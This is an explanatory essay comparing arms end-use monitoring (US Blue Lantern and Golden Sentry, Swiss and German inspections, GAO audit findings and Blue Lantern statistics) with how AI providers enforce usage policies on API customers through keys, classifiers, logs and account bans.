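# What arms end-use monitoring reveals about enforcing use restrictions through API access

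## What do arms exporters and AI providers each try to enforce?

Governments that export weapons usually attach conditions to the sale. For example, a government might sell rifles to another country's army on condition that the army does not pass them on to a militia or a third country. The buyer signs a promise to comply, and after the rifles ship, the seller has to check whether the buyer is keeping that promise. These checks are called end-use monitoring.

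Companies that sell access to AI models attach conditions too. Anthropic, a US company, sells businesses access to its Claude models for use in their own products. Its *Usage Policy* forbids them to develop or design weapons with Claude. Anthropic monitors use for signs of a breach, and it can warn a customer it suspects, or slow or end the customer's access.

Both suppliers want a say in what customers do after they have paid, and neither can watch everything the customers do.

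### End use, end users and diversion

Most of the vocabulary comes from export licensing. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) defines a weapon's end use as its ultimate application and its end user as its ultimate recipient. The word "ultimate" matters because a shipment can pass through brokers, freight companies and ministries, and the exporter cares about who holds the weapon in the end.

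Before approving an export, licensing officials normally ask for an end-user certificate, an official document in which the importing state names the body that will hold the weapons. (A private buyer signs an end-user statement instead.) The certificate usually includes promises too, such as to use the weapons only for national military purposes or to keep them at a particular site. Some buyers promise not to re-export the weapons, others agree to get written consent first, and some certificates set out in advance which re-exports the original seller allows.

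An official who receives a certificate has to authenticate it by checking that the signature and stamp are real. The official also has to verify it by checking that the contents are true, because a genuine certificate can contain false statements.

Diversion is the movement of a weapon from its authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. It can happen before delivery, when somebody obtains a licence with a forged certificate, or years afterwards through theft, a corrupt sale or a gift. Retransfer is a narrower term, and a retransfer with the exporter's consent is not diversion. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Retransfer* (2022) covers a change of end use or end user, or a temporary transfer to a third party, within the same foreign country. The State Department revised the definition in the Federal Register (2016) to make clear that temporary transfers count. An army that lends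 its rifles to the national police for a month has therefore retransferred them if the police were not part of the original deal. Domit and colleagues, among others, also use the word for weapons that cross a border.

Whether a transfer breaks a promise can depend on how the promise is worded. Domit and colleagues describe a Swiss export of more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country in 2003, under a signed declaration against re-export. The following year the recipient government donated some of them to another country in the region for counter-terrorism operations, and that country then lost control of them. Nobody had told the Swiss authorities about the donation, and they treated it as diversion. But the declaration had not clearly defined re-export or distinguished it from a gift or a loan. In 2012 Switzerland adopted wording that explicitly ruled out gifts.

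### Purpose, transfer and security violations

Two US laws, the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, set out three kinds of breach based on what the recipient did wrong. These categories are also useful outside the United States. Their short names come from *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress.

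A recipient commits a purpose violation when it uses a weapon for an unauthorised purpose. The transfer agreement generally sets the permitted purposes. If it doesn't, the Arms Export Control Act supplies a default list, which includes internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That list is broad, and two governments could easily disagree about whether an operation was legitimate self-defence.

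A recipient commits a transfer violation when it gives a weapon to anyone the US government has not approved, even if it doesn't sell the weapon or send it abroad. In one case GAO describes, a US official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the recipient had moved them to a unit without US authorisation.

A security violation is a failure to keep the weapon secure. GAO's examples range from night vision devices that were missing when a US official came to count them to a storage door without the required type of lock. A recipient can commit one without meaning harm. It can also be hard to tell from a transfer violation at first. If rifles vanish from a badly guarded armoury and turn up with a militia, the guards may have been careless or may have sold them.

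The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* (2021) requires the President to run a monitoring programme designed to give "reasonable assurance" of compliance, but only "to the extent practicable". The programme must cover use, transfers and security. However, GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to identify use for unauthorised purposes.

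### What a provider sees when a request arrives

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. To use an AI model through an API, the customer's software sends text over the internet to the servers that hold the model. The model runs on those servers, which send back its answer. The customer never receives a copy of the model.

A business that wants to use Claude this way opens an account and, in the simplest arrangement, creates a key. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes API keys as static secrets that the customer passes on every request, so a key works much like a password. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each reply includes a unique identifier for the request and another for the organisation that the key belongs to. Anthropic therefore knows which account a request came from. In the language of export licensing, a valid key authenticates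 the request but does not verify the person behind it, because an employee, a contractor and a thief could all use the same key.

Some customers get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms instead of dealing with Anthropic directly. Amazon and Google run some of those services themselves, which puts another company between Anthropic and the users.

The servers must receive a request's text in a form the model can process, so automated systems there can examine it too. The provider can also look at the volume and timing of requests, and compare a new one with any earlier ones it has kept. How much it keeps varies. OpenAI's *Your data* says that by default the company keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. These logs may include prompts, answers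 and the results of automated checks. Some customers get approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their prompts and answers out of the logs, with a few exceptions. Their text still passes through the servers, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later will generally have no conversation to read.

An AI provider cannot see what a customer does with an answer, and it has no direct way to check the customer's stated reason for asking. A pharmacology student and someone who intends harm could use identical words to ask how a toxin acts on nerves.

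An AI provider may also be unable to see who the end user is. Suppose a company builds a chemistry tutor on OpenAI's models and ten thousand students sign up. All their requests reach OpenAI under the company's single account. The company can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each student that need not reveal a name or email address. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents these codes as a way to trace activity to an individual end user. With them, OpenAI can block one student without blocking the rest. But OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends the codes without requiring them, and a company that omits them risks losing access for all its students because of what a few do. Even with the codes, OpenAI relies on the company to stop a blocked student from signing up again.

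### The rules on AI access

A usage policy is the provider's list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic applies its policy to API customers, to people who reach Claude through cloud companies, and to the end users of other firms' products. The section on weapons covers their design, production and testing, and software for targeting or fire control. The policy restricts conduct and does not exclude entire industries, so a missile manufacturer could in principle use Claude for its payroll.

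Like arms export controls, Anthropic's rules cover both end use, through the usage policy, and end users, through the supported regions policy, which restricts who the customer is and where they are. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to both policies. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the countries whose companies Anthropic does not serve. Location was a weak test, because companies from those countries kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

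Providers rely heavily on classifiers to apply the usage policy. These automated systems label requests or answers as likely violations and can block them. A classifier works from text and can be wrong about the person who wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

A reseller sells access to a model through accounts it controls. Some resellers have the provider's permission, but many do not. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. Like the chemistry tutor's students, a reseller's customers can all appear to the provider as one busy account. Unlike the tutor, the reseller may have good reason to keep them hidden.

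The categories from US arms law apply fairly well to these rules. Designing a weapon with Claude is a purpose violation. Transfer violations include unauthorised resale, lending an account to someone Anthropic has banned, and providing access to a company in an unsupported region. Leaving a key where a stranger can copy it is something like a security violation, though the stakes are different because an arms buyer has to guard the weapon itself, while an API customer guards only the key and the provider guards the model.

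Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is harder to classify. Anthropic forbids it without permission. It is a purpose violation in terms of what the customer does with the answers, but its effect is closer to a transfer, because some of the original model's ability ends up in a model that the provider does not control. Arms law also covers copying, since the U.S. Code requires the monitoring programme to prevent the diversion of technology inside a weapon through reverse engineering.

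### Three meanings of "constraining misuse"

A supplier that claims to constrain misuse may mean that it prevents misuse, detects it, or denies further supply to whoever is responsible. Prevention comes before the harm, as when an official refuses an export licence or a classifier blocks an answer before the customer can read it. Detection means finding out that a customer has broken the conditions, and ideally which customer. Denying further supply means that a government stops selling to the buyer, or an AI provider closes the account.

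A supplier can manage one of these and fail at the others. Swiss media reported grenades of the exported type in Syria in 2012, eight years after the donation, so Switzerland learned of a diversion that the signed declaration had not prevented. Conversely, a classifier can stop a dangerous answer without the provider learning who wanted it. Closing an account does not always shut out the person who used it.

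Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates misuse of Claude and whose work covers detection, denial and prevention. The investigators look for suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers, hoping to prevent the next case. Most of this work starts after somebody has already used the model. The number of banned accounts is therefore evidence of detection and denial, but neither that number nor a count of weapons inspections shows how much misuse went unnoticed. A fair assessment of arms monitoring or API restrictions has to cover prevention, detection and denial separately.

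After delivering a rifle, an arms exporter can protest, ask for it back or refuse further sales, but whoever holds the rifle can still use it. When an AI model stays on the provider's server, the customer needs the provider for every answer, and the provider can refuse the next request. How well this works depends on whether the provider recognises misuse in time and whether a customer it turns away can return under another name.

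## How do governments check exported weapons, and what follows a violation?

The US government runs two monitoring programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers sales by American companies to foreign buyers, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Switzerland and Germany have smaller schemes, in which officials visit the buyer and ask to see the weapons, but few other exporting countries make such visits.

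US records suggest that officials are better at noticing problems with exported weapons than at following them up. If a rifle is missing, someone has to establish what happened to it and whether the buyer broke the agreement. The exporting government then has to decide what to do about a buyer that may well be an ally.

### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

An American company needs an export licence from the State Department to sell weapons abroad. GAO explains that the company can then deal directly with the foreign buyer. Because the US government is not a party to the sale, the licence application is its main chance to find out who is buying the weapons and why.

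The application names the buyer and usually some other parties, such as freight companies and brokers. Officials compare those names with a watch list of people and companies that have caused concern before. If a name matches, they review the application more closely, but a match alone does not decide the outcome.

The department checks only some of these sales, and officials choose the ones that look risky. Warning signs include a buyer with no history of dealing in military goods, an order for spare parts for an aircraft that the buyer's air force does not fly, and a shipping route through a country that makes no sense as a stopover.

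A check can take place at three points:

- **Pre-licence:** embassy staff find out whether the buyer exists, whether it really placed the order and whether it has a plausible use for the goods.
- **Pre-shipment:** the department has granted the licence but the goods have not left, so officials can still stop them.
- **Post-shipment:** officials establish whether the goods reached the authorised buyer and are still there.

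Embassy staff may contact the buyer, ask the host government about the buyer or visit the site. They can prevent a diversion only if they check before shipment. A later check can detect a diversion and may affect the buyer's next application.

Officials call a check unfavourable if they cannot verify the facts or if what they find does not match the licence. An unfavourable check can mean that the goods went to the wrong people, but also that the buyer never ordered them or did not answer the embassy's questions.

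### Golden Sentry and government sales

In fiscal year 2024 the US government transferred weapons, services and other security assistance worth $117.9 billion, which GAO describes as an all-time high. Defense Department teams at US embassies, called security cooperation organisations, do most of the monitoring. They also manage the arms transfers and deal with the recipient's officers on other business, so they have to stay on good terms with the army they are checking.

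Routine monitoring, one of Golden Sentry's two levels, applies to everything without a special designation. Embassy officials must check at least one American-supplied item each quarter, usually while at a base for another reason. On one visit that GAO's auditors joined, officials saw some American helicopters undergoing maintenance. A form they filled in afterwards included a question about whether they had reported a potential violation, and they noted that they had found none.

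Four checks a year is a low minimum for a country that may have received thousands of items. A routine check can also involve little more than looking at whatever equipment is there.

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter, and the Defense Department reserves it for items it considers highly sensitive. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) describes the usual steps. Officials record each item's serial number before delivery. Every year they find each item and check its number against the list. They also record whether the recipient has fired, lost or destroyed any.

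The yearly visit includes an assessment of the weapons' storage site. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if he found one broken, examined the missile inside for signs of tampering. An enhanced check can therefore establish that a particular missile is still in the right storehouse and that nobody appears to have opened it.

Inspecting exported weapons depends on access to the sites where they are stored. Several embassy teams told GAO that fighting or restrictions by the recipient had kept them away from sites holding weapons under enhanced monitoring.

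Ukraine was the hardest case. By the end of September 2023, the United States had authorised about $42 billion of security assistance under the two main programmes for the country. It applied enhanced monitoring to seven types of item, including certain night vision devices and air-to-air missiles, and routine monitoring to everything else, from tanks to medical kits.

US officials could not visit many of the places where Ukraine kept these weapons. In 2022 the Defense Department changed its manual so that a recipient in a hostile environment could count the weapons itself and report the results. The change was sensible in wartime, but it meant relying on reports from the army being inspected. In March 2024 GAO found that the department had not formally assessed how well the new procedure worked.

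Officials also sometimes recorded weapons as delivered while they were still in transit, weeks before they reached Ukraine. The department starts its monitoring from these delivery records, so an error could make a weapon look missing when it had not yet arrived.

### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland's scheme grew out of the case of the grenades that reached Syria, described in the previous section. The United Arab Emirates originally bought the grenades and gave some of them to Jordan.

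The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) licenses Swiss arms exports. *Die Schweizer Exportkontrolle von Small Arms and Light Weapons (SALW)*, SECO's report on small arms for 2024, describes a rule, in force since 1 November 2012, that lets SECO reserve the right to check on site whether a buyer has kept its promise not to re-export. These inspections are called post-shipment verifications.

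A foreign government that wants Swiss weapons must generally sign a declaration that it will not pass them to another country without written Swiss consent. If the buyer is outside a group of mostly Western countries, the declaration must also permit a later inspection. SECO requires this even when it has no reason to suspect the buyer. About a hundred states can now buy Swiss war materiel only on these terms.

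Most destination countries agree to the inspection clause, although SECO acknowledges that an inspection intrudes on their sovereignty and can touch on military secrets. They are probably more willing to agree because the clause is standard, so a request for it is not an accusation.

According to SECO's *Forms and templates*, the clause is compulsory for finished products but not for components, and goods sent abroad for testing are exempt.

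SECO's *Dossier* (2025) counts 65 inspections in 40 countries from 2012 through 2024. In 2024 inspectors went to Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. By May 2026 the total had reached about 70 inspections in 42 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*.

SECO approved 1,914 export applications in 2024 and inspected weapons in six countries that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because one visit can cover several deliveries and most Swiss arms, by value, go to countries that do not have to accept inspections. But Switzerland has averaged five or six visits a year, so most buyers can expect to go a long time without one. Inspectors also depend on the buyer's cooperation when they arrive, and Jordan did not cooperate fully in 2025.

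Swiss inspections could become rarer because, on 1 July 2026, Switzerland extended its export exemptions to every member of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. Malta, Croatia and Cyprus, which were half of the countries inspected in 2024, are all EU members, so new sales to them should no longer need the inspection clause.

On 29 November, Swiss voters approved an amendment to the War Materiel Act, with 54.3% in favour (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). Buyers would no longer have to sign promises about passing weapons on, according to Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026).

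The *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (Bundesversammlung, 2026), as the Swiss parliament adopted it, still lets the government demand a declaration when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one. The government will generally waive the declaration for parts that go into an international supply chain.

The right to inspect comes from the buyer's declaration that it will keep the weapons, so without a declaration inspectors have no promise to check. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reported before the vote that inspections could become less frequent for this reason.

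It is hard to predict how much less frequent inspections will become. The government could keep requiring declarations from all the roughly 100 states that now accept inspections, or it could stop requiring them from many of those states. The amendment also lets the government choose when the new rules take effect.

Germany made its own inspections possible in 2015 and has carried them out since 2017. They cover small arms, light weapons (those that a small crew operates, such as mortars), and certain pistols, revolvers and sniper rifles. They apply to state buyers in third countries, which Germany defines as those outside the EU and NATO, except Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland.

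Before Germany grants an export licence, the buyer must agree to a possible inspection and promise not to transfer the weapons to another user inside its own country without German consent. Inspectors later check whether the named recipient still has the weapons. The export control office and the local German embassy organise these visits some time after delivery, because an inspection the next day would show very little.

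The German federal government's report on arms exports in 2025 lists inspections in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil (Bundesregierung, 2026). It describes the number of inspections since 2017 as large but gives no total. It attributes the limited number of exports eligible for inspection to Germany's restrictive policy on small arms.

According to the report, Germany issued arms export licences worth about €13.3 billion in 2025, including the reported value of exports under general licences. Small arms and light weapons for third countries accounted for only about €21 million of that. This is a rough guide to how limited the checks are, because the €21 million may leave out the pistols, revolvers and sniper rifles that inspectors can also check.

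The German scheme covers a tiny part of the trade by value, but value is a poor measure of risk. Rifles are cheap, easy to carry and useful to almost any armed group, so it makes sense to start with them. However, an inspector who looks only for rifles will not find out what a buyer has done with tanks and warships, even though these are harder to hide.

### What happened to 158 incidents

In a September 2025 audit, GAO traced how the US government handled possible violations of the terms of its arms transfers. GAO studied incidents from January 2019 to February 2025, examined 12 of them in detail, and met embassy monitoring teams from ten countries.

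Embassy officials who suspect a violation must immediately tell both the State Department and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which administers Golden Sentry. The agency logs the incident. A State Department office then investigates, and the department decides whether it has to inform Congress.

In February 2025 the log contained 158 incidents. Embassy monitoring was the State Department's main source of information about them, but GAO found several others:

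- Recipients reported 15 incidents themselves, such as lost items and storage problems.
- The US government learned of 12 from news or social media, including CNN, *The New York Times* and X.
- The agency's own compliance visits turned up four.
- US officials learned of two through intelligence.

The 12 media cases show that violations can come to light without inspection rights. Journalists and people posting online can't enter an armoury to count rifles, but they can see the wrong people driving a vehicle on a road or in a video. A yearly count of serial numbers might not have revealed this, or not as soon.

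The log was also incomplete. GAO identified three incidents that had reached the State Department by other routes and that nobody had entered.

Embassy officials do not report everything they notice to the State Department. The department had never clearly told them what to report, and its own officials disagreed. One thought embassies should report any failure to meet the storage rules for sensitive weapons, while another thought embassies could deal with a hole in a fence themselves.

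Embassy officials in four countries said they might try to work with the recipient to fix a security problem before reporting it. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy officials might not inform the State Department about badly secured night vision devices at all, because they worried that a report could disrupt relations with the recipient. This is one official's account of what colleagues might do. GAO did not establish how often it happened, and unreported incidents are hard to count.

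Late reports are easier to document. In 17 cases, the State Department learned of an incident more than a month after the agency did. In one case, Defense Department officials spent over a year gathering facts before they told the State Department.

The State Department's own investigations were the weakest part of the system. Of the 158 incidents, 53 were still open in February 2025, and the department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. The log often gave no hint of what investigators had done:

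| Incidents in the log | Some information from the State Department | No information | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Closed | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Total | 82 | 76 | 158 |

In 30 of the 62 closed cases with some information, the log did not give clear findings, such as whether a violation had occurred. Only 32 of the 105 closed cases therefore had a clear result on record.

The follow-up in individual cases looks worse than the totals suggest. In April 2022 the State Department received a report that an adversary had obtained American weapons, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the log. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible for it told GAO that he had not investigated. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had acquired an American military vehicle, and that case was still open five years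 later.

Other investigations went reasonably well. In January 2023 the department learned that a recipient had moved military vehicles between units of its own government. Officials asked the embassy for details, read the transfer agreements and consulted lawyers. By March they had concluded that the move was not a violation but that the recipient should still correct it. Two years later they were still working with the recipient on the correction.

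The difference seems to have depended largely on which official got the case. The State Department had no required steps or deadlines for an investigation, and its manual did not assign the work to any office. When GAO asked for records, officials had to search their emails. Embassy teams often did not hear how a case ended, and one team took this to mean there had been no violation.

The department told Congress about very little of this. Since January 2019 it had reported three violations, two in writing and one in an informal briefing. The written reports concerned vehicles that a hostile armed group was using in the same country. The briefing was about weapons that a recipient had not secured properly.

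The department must tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a substantial violation may have occurred. Officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed a violation before considering a report, which appears to fall short of that requirement. A separate provision requires a report on any unauthorised transfer that has taken place, whether or not it is substantial. The log listed five apparently unauthorised transfers that officials could not confirm they had reported.

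The log's 155 entries mix grave allegations with minor ones, and some turned out not to be violations at all, so not every entry was a serious violation that Congress should have heard about. The State Department could not show which entries were serious, which were minor, and which were not violations.

Better resources would arguably fix much of this. Embassy inspections find missing equipment, and recipients sometimes admit losses. The failures GAO describes occur mostly after a loss comes to light, and officials said other responsibilities left them little time to write guidance or share results. All six of GAO's recommendations concern things like clear instructions, deadlines and records, and the State Department agreed with all of them.

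The Defense Department was somewhat less receptive to the Ukraine audit. It agreed with five of GAO's eight recommendations, partly agreed with two, and rejected one that asked for clearer guidance on recording alleged violations.

More staff could count more weapons and close old cases, but they would still have to work with the armies they inspect. Hiring them would not fix the problem of officials who keep quiet to protect that relationship.

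### Looking for purpose violations

An inspector who takes inventory can confirm that an army still has its rifles, but not how soldiers used them. Whether soldiers used the rifles last month against an invading force or against peaceful protesters, the inspector finds them back in the rack with the right serial numbers.

This gap underlies GAO's 2022 finding that Golden Sentry was not designed to identify the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes. GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess whether the programme gave the assurance the law requires about how weapons are used, and make a plan to correct any weaknesses.

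Nearly two years later, in September 2024, Defense Department officials told GAO that they were working with the State Department on a study to evaluate the programme. The State Department was separately developing a way to track its investigations, as GAO had also recommended in 2022. State Department officials blamed competing responsibilities for the delay.

In 2023 the State Department introduced one procedure that comes closer to monitoring use. It covers reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first analyse the incident and find out whether an American weapon was involved. They then consider the policy implications, including whether the recipient may have violated its agreement, and decide how to respond. But the process begins only when a report arrives, so someone must first have seen the harm and connected it with an American weapon.

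Evidence of how a weapon was used may not be enough to establish a violation either. In one of GAO's 12 cases, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency reported that a recipient might be using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department concluded that this was not a violation, because the transfer agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It told the embassy to have the requirements clarified. Unclear conditions had caused Switzerland much the same difficulty with its grenades.

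Swiss and German inspections are similarly limited to establishing whether the buyer still has the weapons. Switzerland requires buyers of small arms to promise not to use them offensively against civilians, but visiting a storehouse is a poor way to check whether they have kept that promise.

### Sanctions on buyers

In a commercial sale, the State Department can refuse a licence or revoke one it has already granted. It can also add the buyer or a middleman to the watch list, so that their next application gets more attention. These steps are fairly easy to take against a private company, because the company loses business and the US government usually loses very little.

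US law penalizes violations much more harshly in sales between governments. A recipient becomes ineligible for further weapons if either the President or Congress finds that it has substantially violated its agreement. It stays ineligible until the President determines that the violation has stopped and receives satisfactory assurances that it won't happen again.

The President can allow cash sales and deliveries from earlier sales to continue despite the cut-off by certifying that ending a country's eligibility would have a significant adverse effect on US security. Congress can defeat the certification with a joint resolution finding a substantial violation. The President can veto that resolution, so in practice Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

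The department has rarely needed the exemption, because it judged all three violations it reported to Congress to be nonsubstantial, so none triggered the cut-off. A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of weapons or the gravity of the consequences. Officials told GAO that the judgement was subjective and that they might consider the effect on foreign relations. An important ally could therefore benefit both when officials decide whether its violation was substantial and when the President decides whether to make an exception.

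Officials also said that they would take a country's past violations into account. Their office had not kept consistent records of them.

The State Department has milder options and has used some of them. After one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the recipient and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, a recipient moved American fighter jets to bases the US government had not approved and flew them from there. The department recorded a security violation and wrote to the recipient.

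More often, sales continued. While the 12 incidents that GAO examined closely were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 recipients involved. GAO chose the cases to show a variety of problems, and some may have been too minor to justify holding up a sale. But officials cannot properly weigh a violation before the investigation is finished. In one case, the US government was considering sending a country more weapons similar to one the country might have tampered with in 2023. That investigation was still incomplete in February 2025.

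Germany has a stricter written rule. If inspectors find that a country has broken its promises, Germany will in principle stop supplying it with weapons of war and closely related equipment until the country remedies the violation. According to the Bundesregierung, the same applies to a country that agreed to an inspection and then refuses to allow it. This provision is useful because a buyer with something to hide could otherwise avoid the penalty by keeping inspectors out. The report does not mention any case in which Germany applied the rule.

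SECO is more flexible and considers the result of an inspection when the same buyer next applies. It can also act firmly, as it did with a Polish company in 2024. Keystone-SDA's *645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition reached Ukraine* (2024) reported that ammunition from the Swiss manufacturer Swiss P Defence had apparently reached Ukraine through that company in July 2023. Switzerland does not supply weapons to countries at war, so it would not have approved the delivery.

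The case came to light in November 2023, according to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company*. SECO then investigated and barred exports to the Polish company until further notice. Poland was on the list of countries that do not have to accept Swiss inspections. Even where inspections are allowed, inspectors cannot count ammunition that has already been fired.

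Swiss politicians disagreed about what should follow. Fabian Molina, a Social Democrat, told Swissinfo that SECO had been right to intervene. Josef Dittli, another member of parliament, thought the existing law was adequate for this case but feared that the Swiss defence industry would lose future orders because of it. He wanted re-export promises from countries with similar export controls to expire after five years.

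Switzerland could blacklist the company without ending arms sales to Poland. An exporter does not have that option when the violator is a government, because the country has no other customer. The ban also did not affect the 645,000 rounds the company had already received.

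## How often are exported weapons diverted, and what do the figures measure?

Nobody knows how often exported weapons are diverted. Exporters know roughly how many weapons they have delivered, but they learn that one has been diverted only if somebody notices and reports it.

Some official figures look like diversion rates but measure something else. In fiscal year 2025, 27% of the checks that the State Department closed under its Blue Lantern programme were unfavourable. In June 2023, officials were late in counting 59%, by value, of the most closely tracked American weapons in Ukraine. An unfavourable check or a late count does not mean that the weapons were missing.

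### Blue Lantern results, 2019 to 2025

The State Department reports on Blue Lantern every year. The figures below cover fiscal years 2019 to 2025, except 2023, and come from summaries of those reports by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The counts of unfavourable cases for 2020 and 2025 are estimates based on the percentages.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavourable cases | Share unfavourable |
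|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 101 | 55.8% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | about 43 | 23.8% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 29.6% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | about 95 | 27% |

According to GAO's *Export Controls*, the number of checks officials begin in a year is unrelated to the number they close, because they can close a check in a later year than they began it. In 2024, they began 292 checks and closed 341.

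The 2019 share of unfavourable cases is doubtful because Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives two figures in the same summary. It opens with "more than 40 percent" but later gives 101 cases out of 181, or 55.8%. The opening figure would fit if the 101 cases were actually the favourable ones, leaving 80 unfavourable cases, or 44%. On either figure, the share fell steeply in 2020. A change in which deals officials chose to check is a likelier explanation than foreign buyers becoming so much more honest in a year.

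The summaries also list the causes of unfavourable results. A dash means that the summary gives no number.

| Cause | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad information about a party, or party judged unreliable | 40 | 21 | 47 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Refusal to cooperate | 4 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
| Party not on the licence | 22 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Order or receipt of goods unconfirmed | 13 | 6 | 7 | – | 10 | 20 |
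| Insecure storage | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 5 |
| Unauthorised re-export or retransfer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Existence of a party unconfirmed | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 9 |
| **Sum of listed causes** | 86 | 47 | 106 | 61 | 107 | 118 |

The causes listed for 2021 add up to 106, but only 77 cases were unfavourable. For 2025 they add up to 118, for about 95 cases. Apparently a case can have several causes, as when a company with a poor storeroom also refuses to answer questions about it. In 2019, 2022 and 2024 the causes add up to less than the number of unfavourable cases, so the lists for those years must omit some causes.

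Refusal to cooperate was the leading cause of unfavourable cases in both 2024 and 2025. If each refusal is a separate case, more than half of the unfavourable cases in 2025 involved one. The number was higher in 2018, when the department counted 68 uncooperative or unresponsive parties and closed 585 cases.

### Unfavourable checks and diversion

The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade publication, lists a foreign party's failure to respond among the reasons for unfavourable results in 2022. A buyer who doesn't cooperate may be hiding a diversion, or may be a small, disorganised company that never answered the embassy's letter. Officials can't easily tell which without a reply from the buyer.

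Most of the other causes are just as ambiguous. Unfavourable information about a company may concern its conduct in a different deal years ago. The National Law Review describes an "unlicensed party" as an organisation that took part in the deal without appearing on the licence or application. This could be an arms trafficker's front company or a freight company left off by mistake.

An unfavourable check can even prevent a likely diversion. If embassy staff ask a foreign air force about an order for missile parts and the air force has never heard of it, the check counts as unfavourable, and the State Department can refuse the licence before the parts leave the United States.

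Only one cause on the list, unauthorised re-export or retransfer, describes goods that have clearly gone somewhere they shouldn't. It accounts for two to five cases in each year with a figure. There were three in 2022, yet Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the department documented no instances of potential or actual diversion that year. The department evidently counts these cases separately from diversion. All three could qualify under the broader definition, in which diversion is any movement of a weapon to an unauthorised holder, so the count of zero depends on the definition officials use.

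The department's response suggests that it treats most unfavourable checks as a reason to be careful about future licences, not as evidence of lawbreaking. In 2022 it referred seven of the 67 cases to its compliance office, which investigates possible violations. In 2019 it referred eight. That year, unfavourable checks also led officials to recommend action on more than 130 licence applications, such as denying them or removing one of the parties.

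Results for firearms also cast doubt on whether the unfavourable share tracks diversion. Officials closed 36 checks on firearms in 2022 and found three unfavourable, or 8%, compared with 30% for all goods. Firearms are among the easiest weapons to steal or resell, so one might expect their unfavourable share to be above average. Thirty-six checks are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to read the overall figure as a measure of danger.

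### Why the results don't apply to other sales

In 2021 the State Department began checks on 281 of 19,125 export authorisations and requests, a share GAO rounds to 1%. The share in 2020 was also about 1%.

Officials select these cases for risk rather than at random. Even a match with the watch list usually does not lead to a check. In 2025 the department reviewed 173,514 matches and began just over 390 checks.

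This makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate for all sales from the failure rate for checked ones. For example, if officials check 100 of 10,000 licences and find 27 unfavourable, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.27%, if all the unchecked licences would have passed, to 99.27%, if all of them would have failed.

Neither extreme is believable. Officials look for suspicious deals to check, so the failure rate among the rest is probably lower than 27%. How much lower depends on how well the warning signs predict failure. To find out, officials would have to check some deals that didn't look suspicious.

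Small numbers make comparisons between regions unreliable too. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the region accounted for 2% of the checks begun in 2024, or about six. With six checks, one bad result would produce a share of 16.7%, and three would produce 50%.

Suppose instead that someone had inspected 226 randomly chosen deliveries and found no diversion. If a fraction *p* of all deliveries had been diverted, the chance of finding none among the 226 would be (1 − *p*)²²⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.3%. One could therefore be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.3%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* after *n* random inspections with no diversion, and 3/226 is also about 1.3%.

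Such a result would be useful, but a diversion rate of 1.3% across the 19,125 authorisations and requests of 2021 would still mean about 250 diversions.

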